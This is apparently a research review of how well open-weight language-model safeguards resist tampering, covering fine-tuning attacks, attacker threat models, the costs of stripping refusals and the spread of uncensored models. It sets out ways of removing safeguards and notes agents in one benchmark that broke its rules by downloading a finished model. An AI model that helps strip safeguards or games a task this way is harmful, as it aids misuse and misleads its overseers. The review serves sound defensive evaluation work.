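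Outside researchers also disagree with one another. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) limited the fine-tuning attacks in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* to 16 steps, and TAR was the only one of eight unlearning methods that withstood them. All the tests in the table below used multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, but they didn't all use the same release of TAR.

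| Who tested TAR | Size of the attack | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues, revised paper | 26 attacks, mostly 500 steps | 35% on average |
| Qi and colleagues | 3 attacks of 1,000 steps, 5 runs each | Over 60% in the best run of each |
| Che and colleagues | At most 16 steps | 36% in the best attack |
| Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, lowest learning rate | 510 steps | 31% |
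| Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, highest learning rate | 66 steps | Over 60% |

A developer who had seen only the third row would have called TAR robust and been right about attacks of that size. The last two rows show that the learning rate can matter more than the number of steps.

Qi and colleagues compare work on tamper resistance with research on image classifiers, where published defences have kept failing against slightly modified attacks for a decade. They recommend that developers state exactly what a defence withstands, as safe makers do. A TL-15 safe, for example, is rated to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. Given the record so far, a developer's own figure for tamper resistance is better treated as an optimistic estimate than as a guaranteed minimum.

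### Models that never learned the subject

*Deep Ignorance* is the strongest candidate for an exception, because its filtered models had no dangerous knowledge to suppress. O'Brien and colleagues flagged training documents that contained at least two terms from a list taken from papers on dangerous biology. The strict version of their filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small language model and kept those it classified as harmless enough.

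They also designed their biology test more carefully than most. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard WMDP biology questions, so a model can do well without knowing any biology. They therefore used 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone, and a second set in which the model rates each answer separately instead of comparing the options.

The main 10,000-step result comes from four runs of harmful fine-tuning, two on all the weights and two with LoRA. By the researchers' count, no comparable study had used as many steps or examples. They also tried fine-tuning on harmless text, the test that had revealed TAR's weakness. The filtered models' biology scores did not change, whereas circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's processing of dangerous material, quickly stopped working. This is good evidence that filtering does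 not work by hiding knowledge.

Attacks on the model's internal values were a partial exception. They worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but not on the second set. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned tricks for choosing among options.

The figure of 10,000 steps still comes from the people who built the safeguard. All four runs used the same learning rate, and that setting made a large difference for TAR. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks might recover more than theirs did. Success with one filter also doesn't mean that another will work. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, and they note that developers rarely publish enough about their filters for anyone to find out why.

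The clearest failure occurred when the prompt supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues found this using an open-book test of 1,000 questions, each shown with a summary of the biology paper it came from. Circuit breaking was the added safeguard that helped, but fine-tuning removed its effect.

How much this matters depends on who does the searching. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper can read it without the model, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues note that experts are better than novices at finding technical answers online. The same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search engine would still be less useful than an unfiltered model with one, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this on large models.

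Either way, testing with fine-tuning attacks does not reveal this weakness. More generally, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that defences built to withstand fine-tuning can fail against tampering that needs no training.

### Why missing information is no guarantee

In October 2026 Rosati, Carbo and colleagues disproved a general rule that might seem to explain the results of *Deep Ignorance*: if a model lacks the information, an attacker has to teach it, and teaching takes many steps. Because the rule fails, a developer who proves that the information is absent still cannot be sure the model will resist attacks nobody has tried.

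They define information as mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another and is zero when the two are independent. For filtering, the two things are the model's weights and the harmful dataset. For unlearning, they are the model's internal representation of a question and the correct answer. A certificate is then a rule that converts the amount of information, I, into a promised minimum number of attack steps, B(I). For every model and attack it covers, it must satisfy

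**B(I) ≤ τ(θ; A)**

where τ, as before, is the loss hitting time of attack A on weights θ.

One example shows that no useful certificate of this kind exists. A model has a single weight, a. Its input x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, its output is a × x, and the correct answer is x. The developer releases the model with a = 0.

1. The output is 0 for every input, so it reveals nothing about the answer. The harmful data never affected a either, because the developer trained only on other data. Both kinds of information are zero.
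2. The attacker's loss is ½(a − 1)², which is ½ at the start.
3. The slope of the loss at a = 0 is −1, so one step of gradient descent (the basic training method) with step size 1 moves a to 1, where the loss is zero.

The attack succeeds in one step, so when the information is zero, a certificate that covers this model cannot guarantee that an attack takes more than one step. A one-step guarantee is empty, because attacking any model that does not already do what the attacker wants takes at least one step.

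A second example from the same paper shows that the measure leaves out how a model's output responds to changes in its weights, which the speed of relearning depends on. The example compares two models whose output is a × b × x. The first has a = 0 and b = 1, and the second has both weights at 0. Both output 0 for every input, so they contain the same information about the answer. The first recovers in one step, as before. The second never recovers by gradient descent, because a small change to either weight alone leaves the output at 0, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't move.

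The proof applies only to certificates that use mutual information alone and cover every model in a class that includes examples like these. The attacks covered must include plain gradient descent with a suitable step size. For filtering, "information" means dependence on one random sample of harmful documents, so a model with none of it may still have learned a lot about the subject from permitted text. The one-weight model's task is also easier than learning biology, because each question contains its own answer. Rosati and colleagues say their result limits what developers can certify and does not make filtering useless. A certificate that also made assumptions about how attacks proceed could still work.

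Their rescaling experiment with the *Deep Ignorance* models is more open to dispute. They conclude that the resistance is an artifact of how the weights are scaled, because the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after rescaling. At the end of the attack, it got 69.3% of its training questions right, and the unfiltered model got 68.9%. On questions outside the training data, however, it scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%. The second comparison is closer to what an attacker wants, because a model can memorize the answers to training questions. With only three runs per model, though, that gap could be due to chance. The experiment also used the unfiltered model as released, while a fair comparison would let the attacker look for a scaling that speeds up the attack on each model.

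The experiment does give a strong reason to try such rescaling in future tests. In a single paired comparison on a much smaller language model that had gone through unlearning, Rosati and colleagues cut the steps to recovery from 280 to 25 without changing any of the model's answers before the attack.

### When one attack does forecast another

The best evidence that tampering tests can predict something comes from Che and colleagues, who studied whether the success of attacks on a model's weights and internal values predicts the success of prompt attacks, which change only the text a user types in. They used eight unlearning methods to make 64 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with suppressed knowledge of dangerous biology, and added the public release of TAR. They tried 11 attacks on each of the 65 models and recorded how far the biology score rose. Five were prompt attacks. The other six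 were two attacks on internal values, one that deletes some of the weights, and three kinds of fine-tuning, one of them on harmless text. The safeguards' developers had not trained against the prompt attacks, so these could stand in for unforeseen attacks.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two harmful fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues then tested a proprietary attack from AISI, which only the team members from AISI could see. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models. This makes fine-tuning useful for cautiously estimating what prompts can extract, and it also took fewer resources to run than the leading prompt attacks.

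An estimate of prompt attacks based on tampering results can be cautious and still be far too high. For seven of the eight methods, the best prompt attack on the most successful version of the model reached between 27% and 39%, while the best tampering attack reached between 57% and 71%. If fine-tuning breaks nearly every model, it will nearly always be true that prompts do no more damage than fine-tuning, and knowing this does little to show which model is more vulnerable to prompts.

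Milder tampering attacks were better at predicting how models would respond to prompt attacks. Models that revealed more knowledge after harmless fine-tuning, deletion of weights or changes to internal values also tended to reveal more under prompt attacks. Che and colleagues built a statistical model to predict the result of the worst prompt attack from the results of four other attacks. Allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation between predicted and actual results modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83. The correlations were weaker for the AISI attack.

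Some evidence also supports testing with a small but varied set of attacks. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in success across all 11 attacks, which means many of them were largely redundant.

The evidence covers a narrow range of models. All 65 come from one 8-billion-parameter Llama, and 64 of them are snapshots of eight training runs, so they are far from independent. Che and colleagues ran a parallel experiment with eight models trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning attacks again tended to be more successful than prompt attacks, but there was no clear correlation between the success of the two, which they attribute to having only nine models. More data would help most here, because most open-weight models depend on refusal safeguards.

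For open weights, predicting resistance to prompt attacks is also less useful, because someone who has downloaded a model can alter its weights. A developer would rather know whether resistance to one kind of tampering implies resistance to another, and the same data are discouraging on that question. The two harmful fine-tuning attacks, one on all the weights and one with LoRA, differed considerably in which models they broke, even though both are standard methods that most testers would group together.

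## Who the tests assume the attacker is

A laboratory test simulates an attack by someone outside the laboratory. Security researchers use the term "threat model" for their assumptions about who that person is, what they want, and what access, skill and resources they have. If real attackers differ from those assumptions, a safeguard can do well in the test and badly after release, or the reverse.

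The table below compares the attackers in three tests from earlier sections with the attacker in OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. Before releasing that model, OpenAI fine-tuned it to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

| Assumption | Tamirisa and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues | Hossain and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
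|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Full, to the released weights | Full, to the released weights | Full, to the released weights | Full, to the released weights |
| Skill | Can fine-tune a model | Can fine-tune a model | Can fine-tune and search for good settings | Expert in machine learning |
| Computing power | Usually 500 steps | 10,000 steps, about 17 hours on two high-end chips | Up to 1,024 steps, 40 trials per attack | A budget in the millions of dollars |
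| Harmful training data | Has it | Has it | Has it | Can collect it |
| Aim | Recover weapons-related knowledge or end refusals | Recover knowledge of dangerous biology | End refusals and keep at least 90% of general ability | End refusals and maximize skill in biology and hacking |
| Stopping rule | Well below the cost of training a new model | Two passes through the data | End of the trials | Short of training a comparable model from scratch |
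| Works alone | Yes, by implication | Yes, by implication | Yes, by implication | Yes, by implication |

Tamirisa and colleagues justify their stopping rule by arguing that an attacker who could afford a significant fraction of the original training cost could instead train a model without safeguards. Most people would give up long before spending that much, because they can usually download some other model. None of the four tests lets the attacker switch to another model.

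### Starting from the official release

Someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse requests can often download one whose refusals someone else has already removed. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 makers of these models and at least 1,011 people or groups who repackage them, and found that only 24% of the makers also repackage. A criminal who downloads one of these models doesn't need to know how to remove refusals or repackage a model.

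*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, found 11,598 such models on Hugging Face, more than three times the number of originals that 10a Labs counted later, though the two studies define their subject differently. The earliest of the 11,598 include GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which their developers released without any safety training. Those models are weak by today's standards, but they show another gap in the threat model, since a tamper-resistance test has nothing to measure when a model has no safeguards.

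Attackers have cooperated before. The 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, led within months to communities for making sexual images of people without their consent. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that members shared ways around the safety measures and versions of the model specialized for explicit images.

OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk concerns help to novices, but the attacker simulated in its test has expert knowledge of machine learning and millions of dollars, which few novices have. A division of labour would also make this combination more plausible, with a skilled group preparing the model and a novice using it. The test would then measure the group's ability to prepare a model for the novice.

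### Whether the attacker has the data

Training data is hardly an obstacle to an attack on refusals. Hossain and colleagues needed only 64 harmful examples to make Llama-3-70B-Instruct comply with most harmful requests. Harmless text can also weaken refusals, and O'Brien and colleagues call this attack exceptionally cheap because it requires no specialist data.

In biology, by contrast, an attacker who wants to restore missing knowledge needs text that contains it. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 documents that the developers of the WMDP exam had assembled. Researchers must apply for access to them. Wallace and colleagues combined public datasets with OpenAI's own, including one built with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. They note that assembling some of this material probably takes more expertise than a novice has.

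Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need for training data holds attackers back. If it holds them back a lot, the biology tests overstate what a novice could do alone, because they give the attacker data that a novice would struggle to get. That data also suits the tests' exams unusually well. Text that raises a model's score on expert multiple-choice questions is easier to find than text that would help someone build a weapon, so an attacker who quickly restores a model's exam score may not be able to restore the more dangerous knowledge as quickly.

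### Whether the attacker changes the weights

An attacker may not need to restore a model's missing knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* showed that its filtered models could answer questions from documents in the prompt, and search tools make such documents easier to supply. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to use a web browser as part of their attack, because earlier OpenAI work had found that browsing substantially improves results on tests of biological risk. Neither Tamirisa and colleagues nor Hossain and colleagues gave their attackers a search tool.

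People also change models by merging them, compressing them or deleting some of their weights, and all of these can damage safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have not yet used these methods as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models. The methods can all work without fine-tuning, so resistance to many fine-tuning steps offers little protection against an attacker who uses only them.

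### Whether the attacker needs skill

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated wrongdoers. Skill matters less than it did, because a tool released in late 2025 can remove a model's refusals with a single command, according to 10a Labs. AI agents can also now do much of the work of fine-tuning.

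*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do this. Each agent got a small base model, a target exam, one high-end chip and ten hours, but no starter code, training data or recommended settings. The agents found their own data on the web, wrote the training programs and fixed the errors. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5's first attempt was too slow to finish in time, so it restarted with less training data. It raised the base model's score on a programming test from zero to 37.3%. The run cost $4.62 in fees for the agent and at most about $30 in computing time.

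Across all the tasks, the best agent raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' assistant versions of the same models scored 51.1%, and showing the base models a few worked examples raised their score to 18.1%. The agents did much better on some narrow tasks. One trained a Google model to 89% on a test of using software tools, where Google's own version scored 67%. These agents date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones are probably better. *AutoTrainess* (2026) improved results on the same benchmark by giving agents ready-made procedures for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation.

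Removing refusals looks more like a narrow task than a broad one, because it changes one behaviour and a program can grade the result. But none of the tasks in PostTrainBench involved removing safeguards, and the best agents ran on commercial assistants with safeguards of their own, which might refuse such a job or report the customer. The open-weight agents, which nobody can monitor, were weaker. GLM 5 scored 13.9% and Kimi K2.5 scored 10.3%, both lower than the base models scored when given worked examples.

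Some agents broke the rules by downloading a finished assistant model instead of training one. Criminals aren't bound by that rule, and for most of them downloading a model would be the sensible choice.

### Which crimes the tests have in mind

O'Brien and colleagues tested biology, Wallace and colleagues tested biology and hacking, and Tamirisa and colleagues tested biology, chemistry, hacking and general harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues relied on general harmful requests. Focusing on weapons is reasonable if the aim is to prevent a rare catastrophe, but much of the recorded misuse of AI is fraud, computer intrusion and sexual imagery.

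For sexual imagery, the tests also examine the wrong type of model. All four concern language models, while Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes the arrival of open image generators in 2021 and 2022 as a turning point that brought in people without technical expertise. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, assessed 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. It argues that researchers built detectors for a threat that did not arrive while sexual imagery and voice-clone fraud grew. Tamper-resistance researchers could make the same mistake if they test only language models.

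*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) tested how much useful information models give, over several turns of conversation, about romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company executives. It chose these crimes because they are common and costly, and romance fraud alone costs people in the UK £106 million a year. The models gave only limited actionable information.

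That is reassuring about one kind of help, but a fraudster may want labour more than information. Someone running a romance scam needs hundreds of affectionate messages, which a model will write for anyone even with all its refusals intact. Tamper-resistance tests can't predict this kind of misuse because it requires no tampering.

### The strongest attacker and the usual one

Hossain and colleagues report the strongest attack they could find, and OpenAI explicitly searched for the worst case. Tamirisa and colleagues mainly report an average over their attacks, as do O'Brien and colleagues, but specialists designed those attacks too. Searching for the worst case can set an upper limit on what attackers can do. Even after the extra training, gpt-oss performed worse overall than o3 in OpenAI's own evaluations. OpenAI had judged o3, a closed model, to be below its threshold for high risk, so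 Wallace and colleagues could argue that attackers with less money and skill would not get gpt-oss over the threshold either. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The argument holds as long as nobody finds a better attack, and attackers can keep looking for one because the weights are public. Wallace and colleagues also compared their fine-tuned version of gpt-oss with rival open-weight models that they had not fine-tuned. As they acknowledge, this understates what the rivals could do, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

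A worst-case test is much less informative when the attack succeeds. Hossain and colleagues broke the safeguards of every model they tested, and the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added defences had nearly the same worst-case score. Criminals may well misuse some of these models a hundred times as often as others, but nobody could predict which ones from scores this similar.

To forecast a rate of misuse, testers would need to know how often ordinary attackers succeed. Suppose 10 experts, 190 hobbyists and 800 novices want to remove a particular model's safeguard. With the current safeguard, 90% of the experts, 50% of the hobbyists and 5% of the novices succeed, which is 144 people (9 + 95 + 40). A better safeguard cuts success to 10% for hobbyists and 1% for novices but makes no difference to experts, so 36 people succeed (9 + 19 + 8), a fall of 75%. A test that simulates only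 experts would not detect this fall, because their success rate is 90% with either safeguard.

The advantage disappears if one of the experts publishes a stripped copy. If nine in ten of all these people can find and run it, about 900 end up with a stripped model under either safeguard. The strongest attacker then matters a great deal, mainly because they can supply the others.

A test of typical attackers would recruit people with ordinary skills, give them a realistic amount of time, let them use whatever they can find online and count how many end up with a useful model. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues similarly measures how long hired attackers take, though for guarded assistants. Weakening a simulated attack is a poor substitute. Hossain and colleagues tried a weaker attack in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful, but a search program still chose the settings.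 A customer of a commercial fine-tuning service might use so few harmful examples to avoid notice, but someone with a private copy of the model has no reason to.

### Safeguards lost by accident

Some people weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) started with versions of Llama 3 that gave no harmful answers in its test and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. The share of attacks that produced harmful answers rose to 59.6% for one version and 85.7% for another. Two other skills the models had learned in training declined much less, so a developer who checked only whether the model still worked might not notice that its safeguards had weakened.

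The filters that companies place around a model can fail in the same way. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studied guard models, which are classifiers that screen requests before they reach an AI agent. Companies often adapt guard models using their own harmless data, such as medical conversations or legal documents, and the study found that this damaged safety more than it did in general-purpose models. A company that adapts both its assistant and its guard could therefore accidentally lose both layers of protection.

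These changes can spread. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organizations reuse models that others have fine-tuned and posted on public sites, without repeating the original safety training. It examined nine models descended from a small Llama and five from a small Qwen. The sample favours well-documented models and deliberately includes some unsafe ones, so it can't show how common the problem is.

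Hossain and colleagues include accidents in TamperBench, but they search for the most harmful settings in those tests too. No developer with an innocent purpose would choose settings that way, so the scores probably overstate the harm from a typical accident.

A defence can also help against accidents without stopping attackers. Under harmless fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness of 0.35, which a defence called CRL lowered to 0.26. Under malicious attack, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL. A developer could reasonably adopt CRL to protect honest customers, but a single score combining the two situations would not show where it helps.

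When a developer accidentally weakens a model's safeguards, the people who might misuse it are the users of a product that the developer believes is safe. A forecast of misuse has to count these users, some of whom may ask for harmful help only because it is available.

### What terrorists would choose

The biology tests matter most if terrorists or other violent people would use a model with its safeguards removed. Specialists in terrorism disagree about whether they would, but largely agree that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable and simple tools. The Provisional IRA, for example, set off bombs with a pocket timer sold to remind motorists when their parking ran out. Al-Qaeda put considerable resources into chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never showed that it could use them in a serious attack, while attackers with knives and vehicles have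 killed many people.

Because of this history, sceptics expect less from AI. They accept that it speeds up propaganda, translation and research on targets, but terrorists could already do all of these. An unusual weapon would still require skill and materials that a chatbot can't supply. Chatbots also make mistakes, and using a commercial one may leave evidence for the police. Sceptics think governments that focus on imagined catastrophes divert money and attention from more likely attacks.

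The opposing argument also rests on attackers' preference for simple tools. A stripped model is free to download, easy to use and hard to detect when it runs on a private machine. It requires no account, and no provider can read the requests or cut off access. People who make this argument also doubt that AI has to reveal a decisive secret to be dangerous. Someone becoming radicalized alone may benefit from many small kinds of help over a long conversation, such as a corrected mistake or encouragement.

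Much of the disagreement comes from treating whether attackers would use a stripped model and whether it would help them as one question. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman listed qualities that make a weapon attractive to terrorists, including being obtainable, uncomplicated, safe to use, reliable and destructive. Stripped models do well on the first three. Those qualities make a terrorist more likely to choose one (C in the formula for added harm), but they don't establish an increase in the chance that an attack succeeds (U).

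Reliability is the weakest part of the case for using models with their refusals removed. Removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities, and the largest open-weight models need far more computing power than most people have at home. A novice may be unable to tell when a fluent answer is wrong, and a mistake with explosives or pathogens can make the attack fail or kill the attacker.

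## What removing a safeguard costs, and who has to pay

Tamper-resistance tests usually count fine-tuning steps, but an attacker pays for computing time, data and labour. Estimating the cost of those steps shows who could afford to remove a safeguard. However, most people who use a model with its safeguards removed had no part in removing them, so who can afford the removal matters less than it seems to.

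### The price of 10,000 steps

The 10,000-step attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or 34 chip-hours. Renting the chips would cost $68 at $2 per chip-hour, or about $200 at $6. This is close to the "tens of dollars" that Casper and colleagues estimated, though the attack took hours rather than minutes. At the same price per step, each of the 1,000-step attacks that broke TAR would cost between $7 and $20.

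Larger models cost more to alter. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for removing the refusals from GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model with strong hacking skills. The work took Anthropic's researchers about 2,200 chip-hours, or roughly $4,400. The model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests before the change and between 2% and 12% afterwards, with no loss on science questions. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in showing that safeguards on open models are cheap to remove. But other people had put altered versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release, which makes a low cost easy to believe.

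All these figures cover computing time and leave out most other expenses. Anthropic estimates that a team that had done the job before would need about 600 chip-hours, or $1,200. The other $3,200 is roughly what inexperience adds to the computing bill. Labour could easily cost more than the chips. An engineer working for two weeks at $100 an hour would add $8,000.

Failed attempts also add to the cost. At $200 each, the 40 trials that Hossain and colleagues allowed per attack would cost $8,000. For a knowledge safeguard, the attacker also has to find suitable training text.

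Another weakness of the $200 figure is that it is the cost of one failed attack. The filtered models resisted for all 10,000 steps. Restoring the knowledge in the same way would cost more, but nobody has measured how much.

### Keeping a $10,000 attacker out for three years

Developers can't strengthen a safeguard in weights they have already published, and the cost of breaking it keeps falling. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.4 times a year, and that better training methods cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Together, these estimates imply that training to the same level of performance becomes about 4.2 times cheaper each year (1.4 × 3).

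Suppose a developer wants to keep out anyone with a budget of B dollars for t years, while costs fall by a factor of r each year. Breaking the safeguard today must then cost at least

**C = B × rᵗ**

For a budget of $10,000 and a period of three years:

- If only hardware improves, C = $10,000 × 1.4³, or about $27,000.
- If training methods improve as well, C = $10,000 × 4.2³, or about $740,000.

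These costs are about 140 and 3,700 times the $200 spent on the filtered models.

The higher requirement is probably too strict. Much of the progress in training methods comes from better designs and data for new models, which don't make it easier to alter weights that are already public. An attacker can still benefit indirectly by waiting for a newer, smaller model that does the same job and removing its safeguard instead.

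Most published tests used models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might be harder to break. A simple way to express this is a power law:

**C = C₀ × (N / N₀)ᵏ**

- **N₀** is the size of a model whose safeguard has a known removal cost, **C₀**.
- **N** is the size of the larger model, and **C** is the cost of removing the same safeguard from it.
- **k** sets how fast the cost grows. If k is 1, a model ten times larger costs ten times as much to break. If k is 2, it costs a hundred times as much.

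A reasonable first guess for k is about 1, because the computation per fine-tuning step grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. k would exceed 1 only if larger models also withstood more steps. They may well withstand fewer, since larger models tend to learn more from each example and are better at working out missing knowledge from related subjects.

The table gives the value of k that would stop an attacker with a $10,000 budget for three years. It starts from three possible costs of removing the safeguard from a 7-billion-parameter model. Only the $200 figure comes from an experiment.

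| Cost to break the 7-billion model today | 70 billion parameters, costs fall 1.4× a year | 70 billion, 4.2× a year | 700 billion, 1.4× a year | 700 billion, 4.2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| $1,000 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| $10,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If k is 1 and the starting cost is $200, breaking the safeguard on a 700-billion-parameter model would cost $20,000 today. That would fall to $10,000 after about two years at the slower rate, or after six months at the faster one. Breaking the safeguard on a 70-billion-parameter model would cost $2,000, which the attacker could afford immediately.

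Nobody seems to have published a measurement of k for any safeguard. Hossain and colleagues' small trial of larger models measured harmfulness within a fixed budget, not the cost of reaching a given level of harmfulness. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so the $4,400 attack on it provides a rare cost figure for a model of that size. That figure can't be combined with the $200 to estimate k, because one attack removed refusals and the other tried to restore knowledge. To measure k, researchers would have to put the same safeguard on models of several sizes and search for the best attack on each.

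### Why training from scratch sets a ceiling

No safeguard can cost an attacker more than training an equivalent model from scratch, as the stopping rule used by Tamirisa and colleagues implies. This maximum cost is falling too. Evo 2, a model with 40 billion parameters trained on DNA sequences instead of text, cost an estimated $10 million to train. If only hardware improves, the cost of training a similar model will take about 13 years to fall to $100,000. At the faster rate, it will fall below $100,000 in just over three years and below $10,000 in about five. The faster rate is a better guide here than it was for removing a safeguard, because someone who trains a new model can use every improvement in method.

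In practice, the most computation an attacker would need is probably much less than full training takes, because the attacker has to supply only what the model is missing. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8% of the documents. If those were of average length, training the finished model on all of them would take about a twelfth of the computation of the main training stage. Most of them were probably harmless, so an attacker who could pick out the useful ones would need less.

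### One person pays and the rest download

The calculation so far assumes that each attacker removes the safeguard alone. Once someone publishes a copy without the safeguard, the removal cost is spread over everyone who uses that copy. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that the uncensored models on Hugging Face had been downloaded an average of 15,461 times each. Dividing the removal cost by that number gives the following costs per download.

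| Cost of removing the safeguard | Cost per download |
|---|---|
| $200, the unsuccessful attack on the filtered models | 1 cent |
| $4,400, Anthropic's cost for GLM-5.3 | 28 cents |
| $27,000, the lower three-year requirement | $1.75 |
| $740,000, the higher three-year requirement | $48 |

Even a safeguard strong enough to meet the higher requirement would cost each user less than a typical video game.

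The average is a rough guide to any one model, because a few models get a large share of the downloads. The tenth most downloaded had more than 2.5 million, so the top ten together account for at least 14% of the total. One person or program may also download the same model many times, and far fewer people can run a very large model. If only 100 people used GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, the $4,400 cost of removing them would come to $44 each.

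Whoever strips a model's safeguards pays the full cost, and other users can usually get the stripped model for free. A cost barrier therefore works only if nobody willing to publish the stripped model will pay to make it. Suppose each of the 1,055 makers that 10a Labs identified had a 1 in 200 chance of paying to strip a particular model. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one of them would do it is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁵⁵, or more than 99%.

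A business, rather than a criminal or a hobbyist, may pay to remove a model's safeguards. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model with the safeguards removed. 10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies of it on Hugging Face, where anyone can download them for free. The same volunteers who repackage hobbyists' models made these copies.

The Heretic tool, which automated safeguard removal in November 2025, offers a partial test of whether the difficulty of removal limits use. After it appeared, the output of new stripped models rose from about 89 a month to about 338, and the number of makers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055, so easier removal clearly increased supply.

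10a Labs counted about 30 new GitHub applications a month built on stripped models in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, months before Heretic appeared, as Ollama, a program and online library for running models on a personal computer, matured. Of the applications, 43% mention Ollama in their documentation and 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. This suggests that the inconvenience of running stripped models limited their use more than the difficulty of removing refusals did. However, this inference rests only on timing, and a language model sorted the code without human checks. The data also cover only public code, so they provide little evidence about criminals who keep their tools private.

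Repackaging may be easier to disrupt than removal. Most makers (61%) published only one stripped model, but three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies. One takes public requests and has about 3,000 discussions with users. Hugging Face no longer hosts another, which had published 936 repackaged models, but 10a Labs says copies of that account's work persist elsewhere.

### What Hugging Face allows

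Counts of the stripped models on Hugging Face differ partly because researchers counted in different ways. Stokel-Walker's figure of more than 6,500 in July 2026 depends on the tags uploaders chose, while 10a Labs searched by keyword and had a language model classify the results. 10a Labs also counted pages on the site, so the same weights posted in two formats count twice.

Models with labels such as "uncensored" don't always comply with unsafe requests. 10a Labs cites a survey by Sokhansanj of 8,608 such models, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Someone who downloads one may therefore still need a little effort to try several and find one that complies reliably.

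Hugging Face's content policy restricts content designed to damage systems or get into them without permission, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Whether a stripped model breaks these rules depends largely on how its maker describes it, because a model that answers every request is not obviously designed for either purpose. In early October 2026 the site took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same maker still had another stripped GLM-5.3 on the site, available to users who accepted certain conditions. Another maker described its version as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed that it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one version and left the others.

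If the policy depends on how a model is marketed, its maker can comply by giving it a less suggestive name. Stricter enforcement might also push the models to other sites, as happened with image generators. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai, another model-sharing site, banned models designed to imitate real people, and users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

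The main argument for leaving stripped models online is that people have lawful uses for them. Security staff, for instance, need to examine real attacks, and commercial assistants may refuse to help. Hugging Face had this problem after an AI agent broke into its systems in July 2026. Boudier (2026) says in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that the company tried and failed to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. It then turned to an open-weight model that had not been stripped, so the case supports open weights more than it supports removing their safeguards.

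The applications that 10a Labs found also fit a mixture of purposes. General chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document processing accounted for 16% each. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepted in an interview with Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove models' safeguards themselves, but he objected to giving everyone the modified models.

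Both sides could be right, which would make cost barriers even weaker. Businesses and researchers with lawful uses have a reason to pay for removal, and criminals can then use the modified models they publish. To keep such models off the internet, removing a safeguard would have to cost more than the best-funded lawful user would spend, which could far exceed any petty criminal's budget.

### Where a cost barrier still matters

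Cost is most likely to limit misuse of very large models, though the cost of running them may matter more than the cost of removing their safeguards. In the sample from 10a Labs, 41% of entries were models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on ordinary laptops and graphics cards. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, so most people who download a free copy without safeguards can't use it.

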